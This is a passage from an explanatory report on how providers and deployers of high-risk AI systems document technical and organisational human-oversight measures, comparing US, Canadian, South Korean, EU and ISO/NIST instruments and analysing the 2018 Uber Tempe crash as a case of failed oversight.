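Agencies had a year to document that they follow the minimum practices, and they must be ready to report this to OMB. If a high-impact use doesn't comply and the agency's chief AI officer has not granted a waiver, the agency must safely stop using the AI function. The memorandum sets no headings for the compliance record, but it sets seven for the impact assessment that agencies complete before deployment, from the purpose of the AI to the signature of the person who accepts the risk. None of the seven covers how people will oversee the system in use, so an agency that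 treats the impact assessment as its whole file could leave oversight out.

The US and Canadian rules differ most over systems whose output a person reviews. The Canadian directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. In the United States, a use of AI is high-impact only if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect. OMB adds that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

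In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, issued advice on hiring that gives the reviewer much more weight. ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* reports that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an authorised official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. Résumé screening can therefore fall outside the high-impact rules, provided that the deciding official reviews the underlying record and doesn't rely solely on the AI's summary. The advice is meant to make way for more AI use in hiring, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

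OPM's advice is defensible for tasks such as drafting job announcements and checking that a file is complete, which it also covers. The full set of minimum practices would be a lot of work for a tool that drafts announcements. The advice is harder to defend for résumé screening, where the official's review is an organisational measure and also the reason the duties to train operators and document oversight no longer apply. If an official with two hundred applications and one afternoon reads only the summaries, the use was high-impact all along, but the agency may have no record of how much time the official had.

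The memorandum partly addresses this problem. It presumes that some categories of use, including pre-employment screening, are high-impact. An official who concludes that a use in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary with its justification. A careful agency would use this document to describe the review, including what the official reads, how long they spend on it, and what power they have to disagree. In the EU, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification avoid the problem because having a human reviewer doesn't change whether a system is high-risk.

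### South Korea's duties on businesses

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is the closest of these laws to the AI Act. It applies to private businesses and singles out "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, energy, transport and education. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025), Article 34 requires a business to ensure "human management and supervision" of its high-impact AI. The business must also draw up and keep documents that show what it has done to make the AI safe and reliable. Supervision and documentation are therefore separate duties, and a business would naturally use the documents to prove that it supervises the AI.

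Translations differ on what supervision involves. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes the duty as requiring "a mechanism for human intervention and supervision", which a provider could take to mean a stop button and a review screen. The Future of Privacy Forum's wording sounds more like an arrangement among people. The Korean ministry's guideline, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인* ("Guideline on the duties of high-impact AI operators"), supports the second reading, at least in the heading of section 3.4, which translates as "human management and supervision of high-impact AI". The next section covers the documents, and an appendix has a 17-page form for them, a self-check list and a worked example on recruitment. The ministry released the guideline on the day the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology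 released guidelines on obligations*.

It is less clear who has to write about the people who use the system. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the Act gives little detail on which businesses in the supply chain each duty covers. The law firm Shin & Kim, in *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) ("The AI Basic Act and the content industry"), explains that the Act covers AI developers and businesses that use a developer's AI to offer AI products or services. A company that only uses AI output to make its own content is a "user", and the duties do not apply to it.

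By the same logic, an employer that buys a tool to rank its own job applicants might also be a user, although the AI Act would treat it as a deployer. If so, the supplier alone would have to account for human supervision, even though the supervisors would work for a customer without matching duties. The supplier would need to describe the customer's role in the contract or manual, much as a provider does in the AI Act's instructions for use.

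The Act is binding, but when the Ministry of Science and ICT presented the draft of the accompanying decree, it announced that it would impose no administrative fines for at least a year. The draft required operators to post their key measures on their websites, according to Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. Unlike the AI Act's technical documentation, such a public summary would reach people the system affects.

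### Voluntary frameworks and standards

In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework for voluntary use by any organisation. The framework lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve, several of which concern oversight. Outcome MAP 3.5 calls for the organisation to define, assess and document its processes for human oversight, and MAP 3.4 calls for it to do the same for its processes for oper ​ators' proficiency.

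MANAGE 2.4 is more useful for telling the two kinds of measure apart. It says an organisation should have mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate a system that performs in ways inconsistent with its intended use, and should assign the job of doing so to people who understand that responsibility. NIST therefore pairs a technical measure, the mechanism, with an organisational one, the assigned responsibility. A provider could do the same in its own documents by listing, after each control, the role of the person entitled to use it. For the aid software, the entry for the stop function would then also state whether an ordinary official may use it or has to find a manager first.

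ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes an organisation uses to manage its work with AI. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets these requirements. The organisation must assign roles and authorities, keep evidence that its staff are competent, and draw up a "statement of applicability", in which it lists the controls it has chosen and justifies leaving out any from the standard's annex. The annex includes controls on technical documentation and information for users.

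Most of this is organisational, but it concerns the organisation as a whole, so a customer can learn little from a certificate about how to supervise a particular product. For a provider, the standard overlaps most with the quality management system under Article 17 of the AI Act. The standard may help deployers more, because a certified deployer has to keep evidence of competence, which Article 26(1) to (3) does not expressly require.

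A more specialised standard, ISO/IEC 42105, "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems", is being developed. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025) lists it as a draft that was open to public comment until 16 February 2026. "DIS" stands for draft international standard, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment on a text. As guidance, the document offers recommendations, so an organisation could not be certified against it as it can against ISO/IEC 42001. It is separate from prEN 18229-3, the European draft on human oversight, which could one day give a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. A provider that cites ISO/IEC 42105 should check its current stage and give the edition, since the text may change after the comment period.

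### Who answers for risk inside a provider

The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers may sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security commitments apply to the most capable models, which pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm.

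Commitment 8 covers who at the provider is responsible for managing these risks. An official study, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), analyses its three measures. Measure 8.1 requires the provider to define and allocate four responsibilities:

- risk oversight, which means supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk
- risk ownership, which means managing the risks themselves
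- support and monitoring, which means helping the risk owners and checking on them
- assurance, which means establishing whether the whole arrangement is adequate.

The provider must describe the allocation in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk. Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture. The study focuses on Measure 8.1, which the European Commission thinks most needs clarification, and provides a detailed checklist for it.

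One of the four responsibilities is called "risk oversight", but none of them is human oversight in the sense of Article 14. If the aid software ran on a general-purpose model, the model's provider might make a board committee responsible for risk oversight and senior managers responsible for particular risks. None of these people would ever see the amount that the software proposed for a family. The official who does see it works for a different organisation and handles one case at a time. That official needs to know when to distrust a proposal, how to override it, and who will support a refusal. The model provider cannot answer these questions in its framework, because it may not even know that the office exists, so the company that makes the aid software has to answer them.

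Commitment 8 can still help with the wording of organisational measures. Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers to give overseers "the necessary support" but does not specify what that includes. The list in Measure 8.2 can be adapted fairly well to a public office, where it would mean enough colleagues, a budget, access to the information behind a proposal, and working equipment.

### The instruments compared

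| Instrument | Who writes | What they record about oversight | Are technical and organisational measures kept apart? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK ATRS | The public body using the tool | Human decisions, training, appeals, information shown to staff | Partly; override functions appear with the human process | On central government, as policy |
| Canadian directive | The federal department | A published impact assessment, which sets the level of human involvement | No; it grades measures by impact | On federal departments |
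| US memorandum M-25-21 | The federal agency | That it follows the minimum practices, including training and oversight | No; one item covers human oversight and the fail-safe | On agencies, for high-impact uses |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI developers and businesses offering AI products or services | Documents verifying safety and reliability measures | Not in the list of duties | Yes, with fines deferred |
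| NIST framework | Any organisation that adopts it | Oversight processes and operator proficiency | Partly; one outcome names both the mechanism and the responsibility | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that adopts it | Roles, competence and chosen controls | No; mostly organisational | No, unless a contract requires it |
| ISO/IEC 42105 (draft) | Any organisation that adopts it | Guidance on human oversight | Unsettled while in draft | No |
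| EU code, Commitment 8 | The provider of a general-purpose model | Four internal risk responsibilities | Organisational only | On providers that sign |

A provider that sells in several of these countries cannot use one form for all of them, because a British department will ask what the software shows to staff, a US agency will want to know about a fail-safe, and a Korean business will need evidence of human supervision. The provider can prepare for these requests by keeping one list of oversight measures. Each entry should record whether the measure is technical or organisational and, separately, who has to put it in place, because different authors may document the same measure in Britain and Korea.

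## Why do regulators want both kinds stated separately?

The EU AI Act states the aim of human oversight but doesn't explain why a provider should describe technical and organisational measures separately. Of the five reasons below, legal texts directly support the one about who has to act and partly support the one about exposing gaps. The other three are inferences from how the Act works.

### Five reasons

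An assessor can test a built-in function before sale, but can only read about a procedure that a future customer is meant to follow. This reason is an inference from the timing of the conformity assessment, which comes before anyone sells or uses the system and before the deployer makes its own arrangements. For the aid software, an assessor could press the stop button and see whether the payments stop, but could not watch the two officials who are supposed to be on duty, because no office has assigned them yet. If the file contains only the claim that "the stop function and trained staff prevent wrong payments", the assessor cannot tell how much of it anyone has tested.

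*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the difficulty of balancing simple checklists, which may be ineffective, against resource-intensive empirical tests in the many settings where people oversee AI. Separate entries for technical and organisational measures make this easier. An assessor can use a short test to check whether a stop function works and keep the resource-intensive tests for measures that depend on people. Standards are of little help so far. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the only harmonised standard published by then was on quality management, which concerns the provider's organisation.

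Separate statements also show who must act and therefore who must answer for a failure. This reason has the most support in legal texts. Article 14(3) separates built-in measures from those the deployer implements, and the code of practice for general-purpose models applies a similar idea within a single company. The European Commission's study of the code's Commitment 8, on risk responsibilities, relates it to best practices in other safety-critical industries.

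Separate "technical" and "organisational" headings force the writer to be specific. Without them, "Outputs are reviewed before payment" could describe a screen the provider has built or a job the deployer has to staff. If the provider meant the job and the deployer thought it meant the screen, nobody would review the outputs. The headings don't by themselves identify the responsible party, because the provider and deployer can each take both kinds of measure.

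The third reason is that separate lists of organisational and technical measures make gaps easier to spot than a single account does. A provider may offer a procedure in place of a missing function, for example by telling officials to watch for wrong amounts when the software shows nothing that would help them recognise one. Or it may build a function that no one is assigned to use. Recital 73 partly supports this reason because it covers both types of measure. In the text on AI Act Documents, it also calls for mechanisms that inform overseers' decisions on "if, when and how to intervene". The point that separate lists make gaps easier to spot is still an inference. A later section discusses whether a procedure may ever replace a function.

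Before buying a system, a deployer also needs to know what staff, skills and time it will require. Suppose an office handles 400 aid cases a week and an official needs 15 minutes to check each proposal properly. The checks take 100 hours a week, almost three full-time posts, and may well cost more than the software. A deployer can't learn this from a brochure that promises "full human control".

This reason is also an inference, and the Act supports it only weakly. The instructions for use accompany the system, and the Act doesn't expressly require the provider to supply them before the customer signs. However, the Act defines a system's intended purpose, including the conditions of use, by what the provider states in its sales materials, instructions and technical documentation. So a provider whose system is safe only with three trained officials should arguably say so in its sales materials.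 A careful buyer would ask for the instructions during procurement anyway.

Finally, separate descriptions help investigators work out which layer of protection failed after an accident. The Act doesn't state this reason either, though the ten-year archive under Article 18 would help such investigations. The best supporting example is a road accident in the United States, to which the Act would not have applied.

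### The Tempe collision

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own experimental driving system. The system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. In the AI Act's terms, the operator was the overseer, and Uber was in effect both provider and deployer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events from the car's data and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

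The technical findings begin 5.6 seconds before impact, when the sensors first detected the woman. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

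The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression" and had introduced it because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system was to check the hazard and the operator was to take over if the danger was real. But the system did not alert her when the second began, and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact, as it started to plan a gradual slowdown. Even then it did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that would prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

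The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, since their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

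The organisational findings concern the operator and the people who were supposed to supervise her. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. She looked up about a second before impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

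Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber said that a new tablet had made recording simpler and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no colleague was there to spot a hazard or notice if the operator was using a phone.

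Uber could have discovered the problem from the camera that filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked the recordings of the operator in the Tempe car.

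The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, as well as the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

Uber had no formal safety plan at the time. If it had written one that named both kinds of measure, the entries might have looked like this:

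| Technical entry | Organisational entry | What the two reveal together |
|---|---|---|
| In an emergency, the system waits one second before braking and gives no alert | The operator recognises the hazard and takes over | Nothing prompts the only person who can act during that second |
| Volvo's warning and emergency braking are off in autonomous mode | One operator per car instead of two | Uber has removed a backup of each kind |
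| A camera films the operator | Supervisors check recordings mainly after a complaint | The function exists, but hardly anyone uses it |
| A tablet records unusual events | The operator who watches the road also uses the tablet | The overseer's second task takes her eyes off the road |

Each technical entry looks defensible by itself, because Uber had reasons for suppressing false alarms and turning off Volvo's braking, and it relied on the operator to compensate for both. The organisational entries show that Uber was also making the operator less reliable.

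A written plan would have helped only if someone with the power to object had read it, because the plan itself would not have kept the phone out of the car and Uber already knew every fact in the table. Arizona didn't require companies to apply before testing, so no outsider had to read a plan. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application with a plan for managing both crash risk and operator inattention, and have experts evaluate it before issuing a permit. It also recommended that the federal road safety regulator require companies to submit safety self-assessments, and that the regulator check these for safeguards, including adequate monitoring of operators. These recommendations come closer than the AI Act to an official statement that a safety document should cover both organisational and technical measures.

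The case also shows why investigators need to know how each layer was supposed to work. The car's data show that it did not brake hard, which looks like a malfunction. Investigators can tell that the software was following its design only from the description of action suppression.

A better alert might not have been enough either. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the same operator that it was about to hand over control, and she took the wheel three seconds later. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. One earlier response is limited evidence, but it suggests that Uber needed earlier detection or automatic braking as well as an alert. If a document had given the reaction time beside the operator's task, readers would have had reason to ask before the test whether an alert was enough.

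### Why "a human decides" is not enough

A provider must still describe both kinds of measure even if a human makes the final decision, because human review doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat human oversight as a requirement that a high-risk system has to meet.

Human involvement can matter under one exception, Article 6(3), which lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that does only limited work, such as a narrow procedural task, a preparatory task or an improvement to work a person has already finished. To show that the system's own task is limited, the provider may describe what people do. But according to the Commission's draft, the provider cannot obtain the exemption "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement.

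For public benefits, the draft's example is a system that refers an official to the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines. This could count as preparatory because the system doesn't evaluate the case. A system that makes a specific recommendation does not qualify, because it plays a decisive role. The aid software proposes an amount for each family, so it would remain high-risk even if an official checked every proposal. It would probably also fail to qualify because the exception never covers profiling, which includes automated evaluation of a person's economic situation.

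The exception also covers systems that compare finished decisions with earlier ones, for instance to find officials who depart from the usual pattern. Such a system must not replace or influence the original assessment without "proper human review". The Commission expects this review to be meaningful and comprehensive, and the system to give information about a discrepancy rather than just flag it. Even a provider that wants to stay out of the high-risk class must therefore consider both the reviewer's work and the function that supports it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the provider must also register the system and, before marketing it, document its assessment that the system is not high-risk.

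The consultation on the guidelines closed in July 2026, and Legal 500 reported on 20 November that the Commission had not yet adopted a final version. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt one by the end of the year. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, as the Commission points out, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers can still expect authorities to start from the Commission's reading, and it would be unwise to base a product strategy on the hope that this point will change.

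### Is the division artificial?

A more basic objection is that oversight is a single socio-technical system. People and software affect each other's performance, so a document that describes them separately may misrepresent both. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) considers overseers together with their working environment, and the Tempe findings strongly support the objection.

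The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Improving the software can therefore make its overseer less attentive, so nobody can judge the overseer's reliability without knowing the software's. The tablet is also hard to classify as technical or organisational, because it was a technical improvement that gave Uber a reason to remove the second operator. The NTSB traced the contributing failures within Uber to a single source, the company's inadequate safety culture.

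The objection is right about how oversight works, but it doesn't justify leaving the parts undivided in a document, because describing how one measure depends on another requires naming both. "The system gives no alert while it suppresses braking, so the operator must notice the hazard unaided" names a function, a task and the connection between them. "The operator and the system work together to avoid collisions" is closer to the idea of a whole, but it would have given a reader in 2018 no useful information.

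Stating the two kinds of measures separately also helps when they need repair, because different people have to fix them. After the crash, Uber's engineers changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and they removed action suppression. Its managers put a second person back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. One repair needed both groups. A new camera sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor, who watches the video and decides whether to act. A document can describe this in two entries, one for the camera and one for the supervisor, as long as each refers to the other.

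The criticism would be fair if the two lists had no such references. One would show that Uber had a camera and the other that it had supervisors, and a reader could easily assume that the supervisors watched the recordings. Each entry should therefore name the measures it depends on.

### Does the Act make clear who does what?

Lawyers have also questioned how the Act divides the work of oversight. Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, examined the limits of the requirement while the Act was still a proposal, asking what people must oversee, when, and who those people should be. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the Polish legal newsletter In Principle, finds the final text clear in its general call for oversight but less clear about the particular duties of organisations that use AI.

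Citing empirical research, *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) warns that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. Article 26(2) of the Act fairly clearly makes the deployer responsible for competence, since it requires the deployer to choose competent, trained people. It doesn't mention incentives, although a deployer could perhaps treat them as part of the "necessary support". An office that rewards officials for closing more cases could therefore undermine its own overseers without obviously breaching the article. A few months before the Tempe crash, Uber had rewarded the operator for her performance, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measured whether she watched the road.

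The best reply to the lawyers is that a general law cannot assign every task for every system. The provider knows its system's weaknesses and the deployer knows its staff, so the Act sets the framework and leaves the details to the documents. On this view, the Act's lack of detail is a reason to state each measure separately and name the organisation that must carry it out.

According to Legal 500, the amended Article 25 specifies what information, technical access and assistance the original provider must give to a company that takes over the provider's role. It also requires written agreements with suppliers of AI models, tools and components. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these responsibilities.

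But these changes mainly help companies that build or alter systems. A deployer takes on the provider's obligations if, for example, it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. The office that buys the aid software and uses it as intended does neither, so it gains little from the new Article 25.

Another weakness of the reply is that the provider proposes the division of work, and every task it gives to the deployer is a function it doesn't have to build. The main legal limit is Article 14(3)(b), which covers only measures that are "appropriate" for the deployer to implement. An authority could use that word to object to an unreasonable division, for instance if the provider expected officials to recalculate every amount by hand because the software had no warning for unusual cases. The authority would notice this more easily if the file listed the officials'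 tasks beside the functions meant to support them.

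## How should technical oversight features be described?

Suppose the instructions for the aid software include the sentence "the operator can override the system". An official cannot tell from it whether an override must happen before the office pays the family, whether it affects one payment or all later ones, or what happens if the connection drops halfway through. The sentence is also of little use to an assessor, because a single successful override would make it true.

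### One pattern for every entry

A provider can avoid such gaps by answering the same seven questions about every technical measure. No law prescribes the pattern, but it covers what an official needs to know to use a function and what an assessor needs to know to check it. A full entry for the override could look like this (the details are invented):

| Question | Entry for "Change amount" |
|---|---|
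| What triggers it? | The official selects "Change amount" in a case that the office has not yet paid |
| What does the overseer see? | The proposed amount, its likely range, the main reasons for it, the family's declared income and an empty field for a new amount |
| What can the overseer do? | Enter any amount the law allows and give a reason; the software asks for no second login |
| How fast does it take effect? | The new amount replaces the proposal within two seconds; payments go to the bank at 6 p.m. each day, and no override is possible after that |
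| When does it fail? | If the connection drops, the software shows "not saved" and withholds the payment; if the family's data change, the software calculates a new proposal, discards the official's amount and reopens the case |
| Which version does it apply to? | 3.3 and 3.4; version 3.2 paid the original proposal if the connection dropped |
| What test shows that it works? | On 14 October 2026, testers changed 200 proposals in version 3.4 and cut the connection in 20 of those cases; the software paid the new amount in 180 cases and withheld payment in 20 (signed report in the technical documentation) |

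The row on failure probably takes the most work, because the provider has to look for ways its own safeguard can break. The row on speed is easy to fill in and can reveal just as much. For Uber's test car, it would have shown that the alert might sound 0.2 seconds before a collision.

The version row is worth checking after every update, even one that seems unrelated to oversight. In one of AESIA's examples, the provider of a tool for employee promotions makes it faster because an insurer and a bank have asked for quicker results. The change affects the interface, so the provider also has to revise the instructions for use. A change in a system's logic can also make the overseers' earlier training obsolete, according to the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle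 personal data.

The minimum contents that AESIA's guide 15 sets for point 2(e) of Annex IV (each measure's function, the reporting of results, the signals and the transparency features) answer only some of the seven questions. The guide covers most of the rest in other places:

| Question | What guide 15 asks for |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Operating ranges of the signals; minimum acceptable values for accuracy and robustness |
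| What the overseer sees | How the interface reports results; how confident the system is in them |
| Possible action | The mechanism for intervening or overriding; what each type of user can do |
| Speed | Expected processing time and delay |
| Failure | Typical failures of the results and their causes; how the system gives notice of a shutdown |
| Version | The system's version and date, matched to the version of the documentation |
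| Test | Date, result, versions of the data and the system, signatures of those responsible |

Even if a provider collects all of this, two details will be missing: how long a person has to respond, and how the override or stop function might fail. The guide covers how long the system takes and how its results go wrong, but not these two points.

### Matching a feature to a risk

A provider can describe an oversight function accurately and still have chosen the wrong one for the risk. The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, deals with this choice as part of risk management. The table of contents published by DIN lists a subclause on risk scenarios, then one on the "reaction timeframe", then one on selecting and documenting measures. This order is sensible because a provider cannot tell whether an alert or a stop button will help until it knows how much time people will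 have.

An intervention prevents harm only if three delays together are shorter than the reaction time, meaning the time available before harm occurs: the delay before the overseer learns of the problem, the time the overseer needs to understand it and act, and the time the function needs to take effect. The provider can measure the first and last in its own laboratory, but measuring the second requires a trial with people. The EDPS checklist includes measuring operators' average reaction time, but there the term means the time operators take to respond. The entry should give the slowest times in the trial as well as the average, because if operators need 40 seconds on average and have 60, some may still be too late.

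Clause 5.3 of the draft has three categories of oversight measure, whose names suggest when each is suitable.

Retrospective review suits harm that builds up slowly or can still be undone. If the aid software proposes €15 too little for most self-employed applicants, no single case looks wrong, and the office will notice the pattern only by comparing several months of decisions. It needs logs, a report that compares groups of applicants, and a way to correct past payments.

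Alert-triggered intervention suits problems that the software can detect early enough for someone to respond. One example is an application that is missing income data three days before payment. The official needs the alert, an explanation of what is missing, and the override.

Continuous monitoring suits systems that somebody has to watch while they run, because harm can develop quickly or without any sign that the software would recognise. The overseer needs a live display and a stop function. This category demands the most attention from people, and it can fail badly, as it did with the operator in Tempe.

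The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) considers oversight during operation potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. This reasoning is convincing for a single wrong payment but less so for the self-employed applicants, since an official checking each case in real time would probably approve every one of them.

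The draft has a separate subclause, 5.2.4, on cases where human intervention in real time is technically infeasible. Uber's software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a person to respond. A provider whose own tests show a similarly short interval should build a function that acts automatically, and should not name the operator as the safeguard.

The three categories do not fit every kind of oversight neatly. An official who must approve every proposal before payment is not reviewing past decisions or waiting for an alert, and "continuous monitoring" is an odd name for working through a list of cases. A provider can still use the categories if it also states whether the person acts before or after the output takes effect.

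### Displays and aids to interpretation

A monitoring display shows what the system is doing now. Its documentation should name each value on the screen, give its normal range and state how often the display refreshes. It should also explain how the overseer can recognise old data, because a frozen display looks much like one whose values are not changing.

The entry also has to identify the reader. In AESIA's account of the aid software, the people who grant aid need to know in plain language whether the system follows the aid policy, how accurate its predictions are and whether it treats similar families alike. The technicians need the same information in technical terms. The EDPS also recommends hiding sensitive data that a reviewer does not need. The entry should list what the display hides, or an official may assume the family never supplied it.

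Clause 5.6.1 of the draft standard covers support for interpreting outputs. Training material has its own subclause, which suggests that a provider should not count a training slide about the system's weaknesses as an interpretation aid.

Confidence is the easiest aid to misunderstand, partly because the word can refer to either a score or an interval. A confidence score, such as 0.7, expresses how certain the system is. A confidence interval, which AESIA wants providers to document, is a range, such as €380 to €460. The entry should specify which one the screen shows and what it means in practice. An official can learn very little from "Confidence: 0.7" alone, so it would help to add that, among test cases with scores between 0.65 and 0.75, experienced officials settled on an amount within €20 of the proposal 71% of the time.

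A system can also give a wrong output a high confidence score, especially in a case unlike any in its training data. AESIA gives the example of a family that is refused aid because its data are incomplete or outside the range of the training data. The provider should test whether the score drops in such cases. If it does not, the provider should say so in the entry, and the software needs a separate warning.

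Reasons show which facts influenced the output. They may include a counterfactual explanation, for instance that the family would have received €60 more if its rent had been above a certain level. The entry should state whether the reasons come directly from the calculation or from a second method that only approximates it. It should also warn that a clear and faithful explanation doesn't prove that the result is correct, since the software can accurately explain a wrong amount if somebody entered the family's income incorrectly.

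Known failure conditions are the circumstances in which the system tends to go wrong. AESIA asks for typical failures, their causes and examples of cases the system handles well or badly. A list in the manual meets that request, but an official with forty cases to finish is unlikely to look it up. The provider can make the list more useful by having the software show the relevant warning when a case matches a condition, and by describing in the entry how the software detects a match.

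### Alerts

An alert draws the overseer's attention to something that may need action. The entry should give the exact threshold, the form of the signal, who receives it, and what the software does if nobody responds. For the aid software, an assessor could test "warns if the proposal differs by more than 25% from the family's previous amount", whereas "warns of unusual cases" would be too vague to test.

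The entry should also report how many problems the alert misses and how often it gives a false alarm. If the office handles 400 cases a week and 20 proposals are seriously wrong, an alert that catches 80% of the wrong proposals finds 16 and misses 4. If it also sounds in 10% of the 380 correct cases, it produces 38 false alarms. The officials receive 54 alerts a week, fewer than a third of them justified. A stricter threshold might reduce the false alarms to 8 but find only 10 of the wrong proposals. Neither setting is obviously right, and a deployer cannot choose between them if the provider writes only that the alert is "80% accurate".

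Too many alerts can overwhelm people, and two alerts can call for opposite actions. Subclause 5.2.5 of the draft standard, "overload and conflict", covers these problems as part of risk management. Subclause 5.4.3 covers notifications that the deployer implements, such as alerts sent to staff through the office's own email. For these, the provider should specify what the message must contain and how quickly it must arrive, because it cannot test a mail server it has no access to.

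Some alerts concern the whole system rather than a single case. AESIA wants the file to state the minimum acceptable accuracy and robustness. If the provider cannot guarantee these levels, AESIA also wants the file to explain how the system gives notice that it may be interrupted or shut down. An official who sees such a notice needs to know whether the system's earlier proposals are also affected.

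### Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. Providers often need a separate entry for each of these three functions, and the draft standard gives each its own subclause (5.7.2 to 5.7.4).

Disregarding an output means deciding without it. The official works out the amount from the family's papers instead of using the proposal. The software has to let the official finish the case this way. If the payment form accepts only a proposal or a correction to one, the official cannot really disregard the proposal. The entry should describe how to complete a case without the proposal and whether the official can hide it from view.

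Overriding an output means replacing it with another decision before it takes effect. The entry should specify which decisions the override applies to. An official who changes €420 to €480 may assume that the family will receive €480 every month, when in fact the software returns to its own proposal the next month. The EDPS wants override buttons to be easily accessible, so the entry should also give the button's location and the number of steps needed to use it.

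Reversing an output means undoing it after it has taken effect. The aid office might make an additional payment or reclaim money. Reversal needs the most careful description because software can correct a record much more easily than the consequences. If the family missed its rent because the first payment was too low, an extra €60 two months later does not fully put that right. The entry should give the deadline for a reversal, list other systems that may already have received the wrong amount, and state plainly what cannot be undone. AESIA does not particularly recommend letting a high-risk system act first and correcting it later, since effects on fundamental rights can be hard to reverse.

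The provider should also report how often overseers needed these functions in testing. The EDPS says that a system which needs frequent intervention to work correctly has a deficient design, and that nobody should put it into use until the risks have been dealt with. On that view, if officials used the override in half of all cases, this would count against the system even if the override itself worked very well.

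### Stopping in a safe state

The smart insulin pump example in AESIA's guide 6 shows why "the system has a stop button" is an incomplete description. The system collects the patient's blood values and proposes the next dose. The doctor confirms or adjusts the dose, and the patient fills the pump with that amount and administers it.

AESIA asks for a mechanism that deactivates the system immediately, whatever its level of autonomy, and a continuity plan for restoring the process. Its documentation list includes manuals on how to interrupt the system, but not an explanation of what happens to the patient's insulin afterwards, and the pump example does not include a halt. A provider could therefore complete the list and leave out that explanation, which is the most important information.

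"Stop" could mean at least three things here. The software might stop proposing doses while the pump keeps delivering the dose already in it, which is dangerous if that dose was the reason for pressing the button. The pump might stop as well, which protects the patient from an overdose but becomes harmful if it lasts, because the patient still needs insulin. Or the patient might switch to a plan the doctor wrote without the software, which is safer over a longer period if the patient has the plan and the means to follow it.

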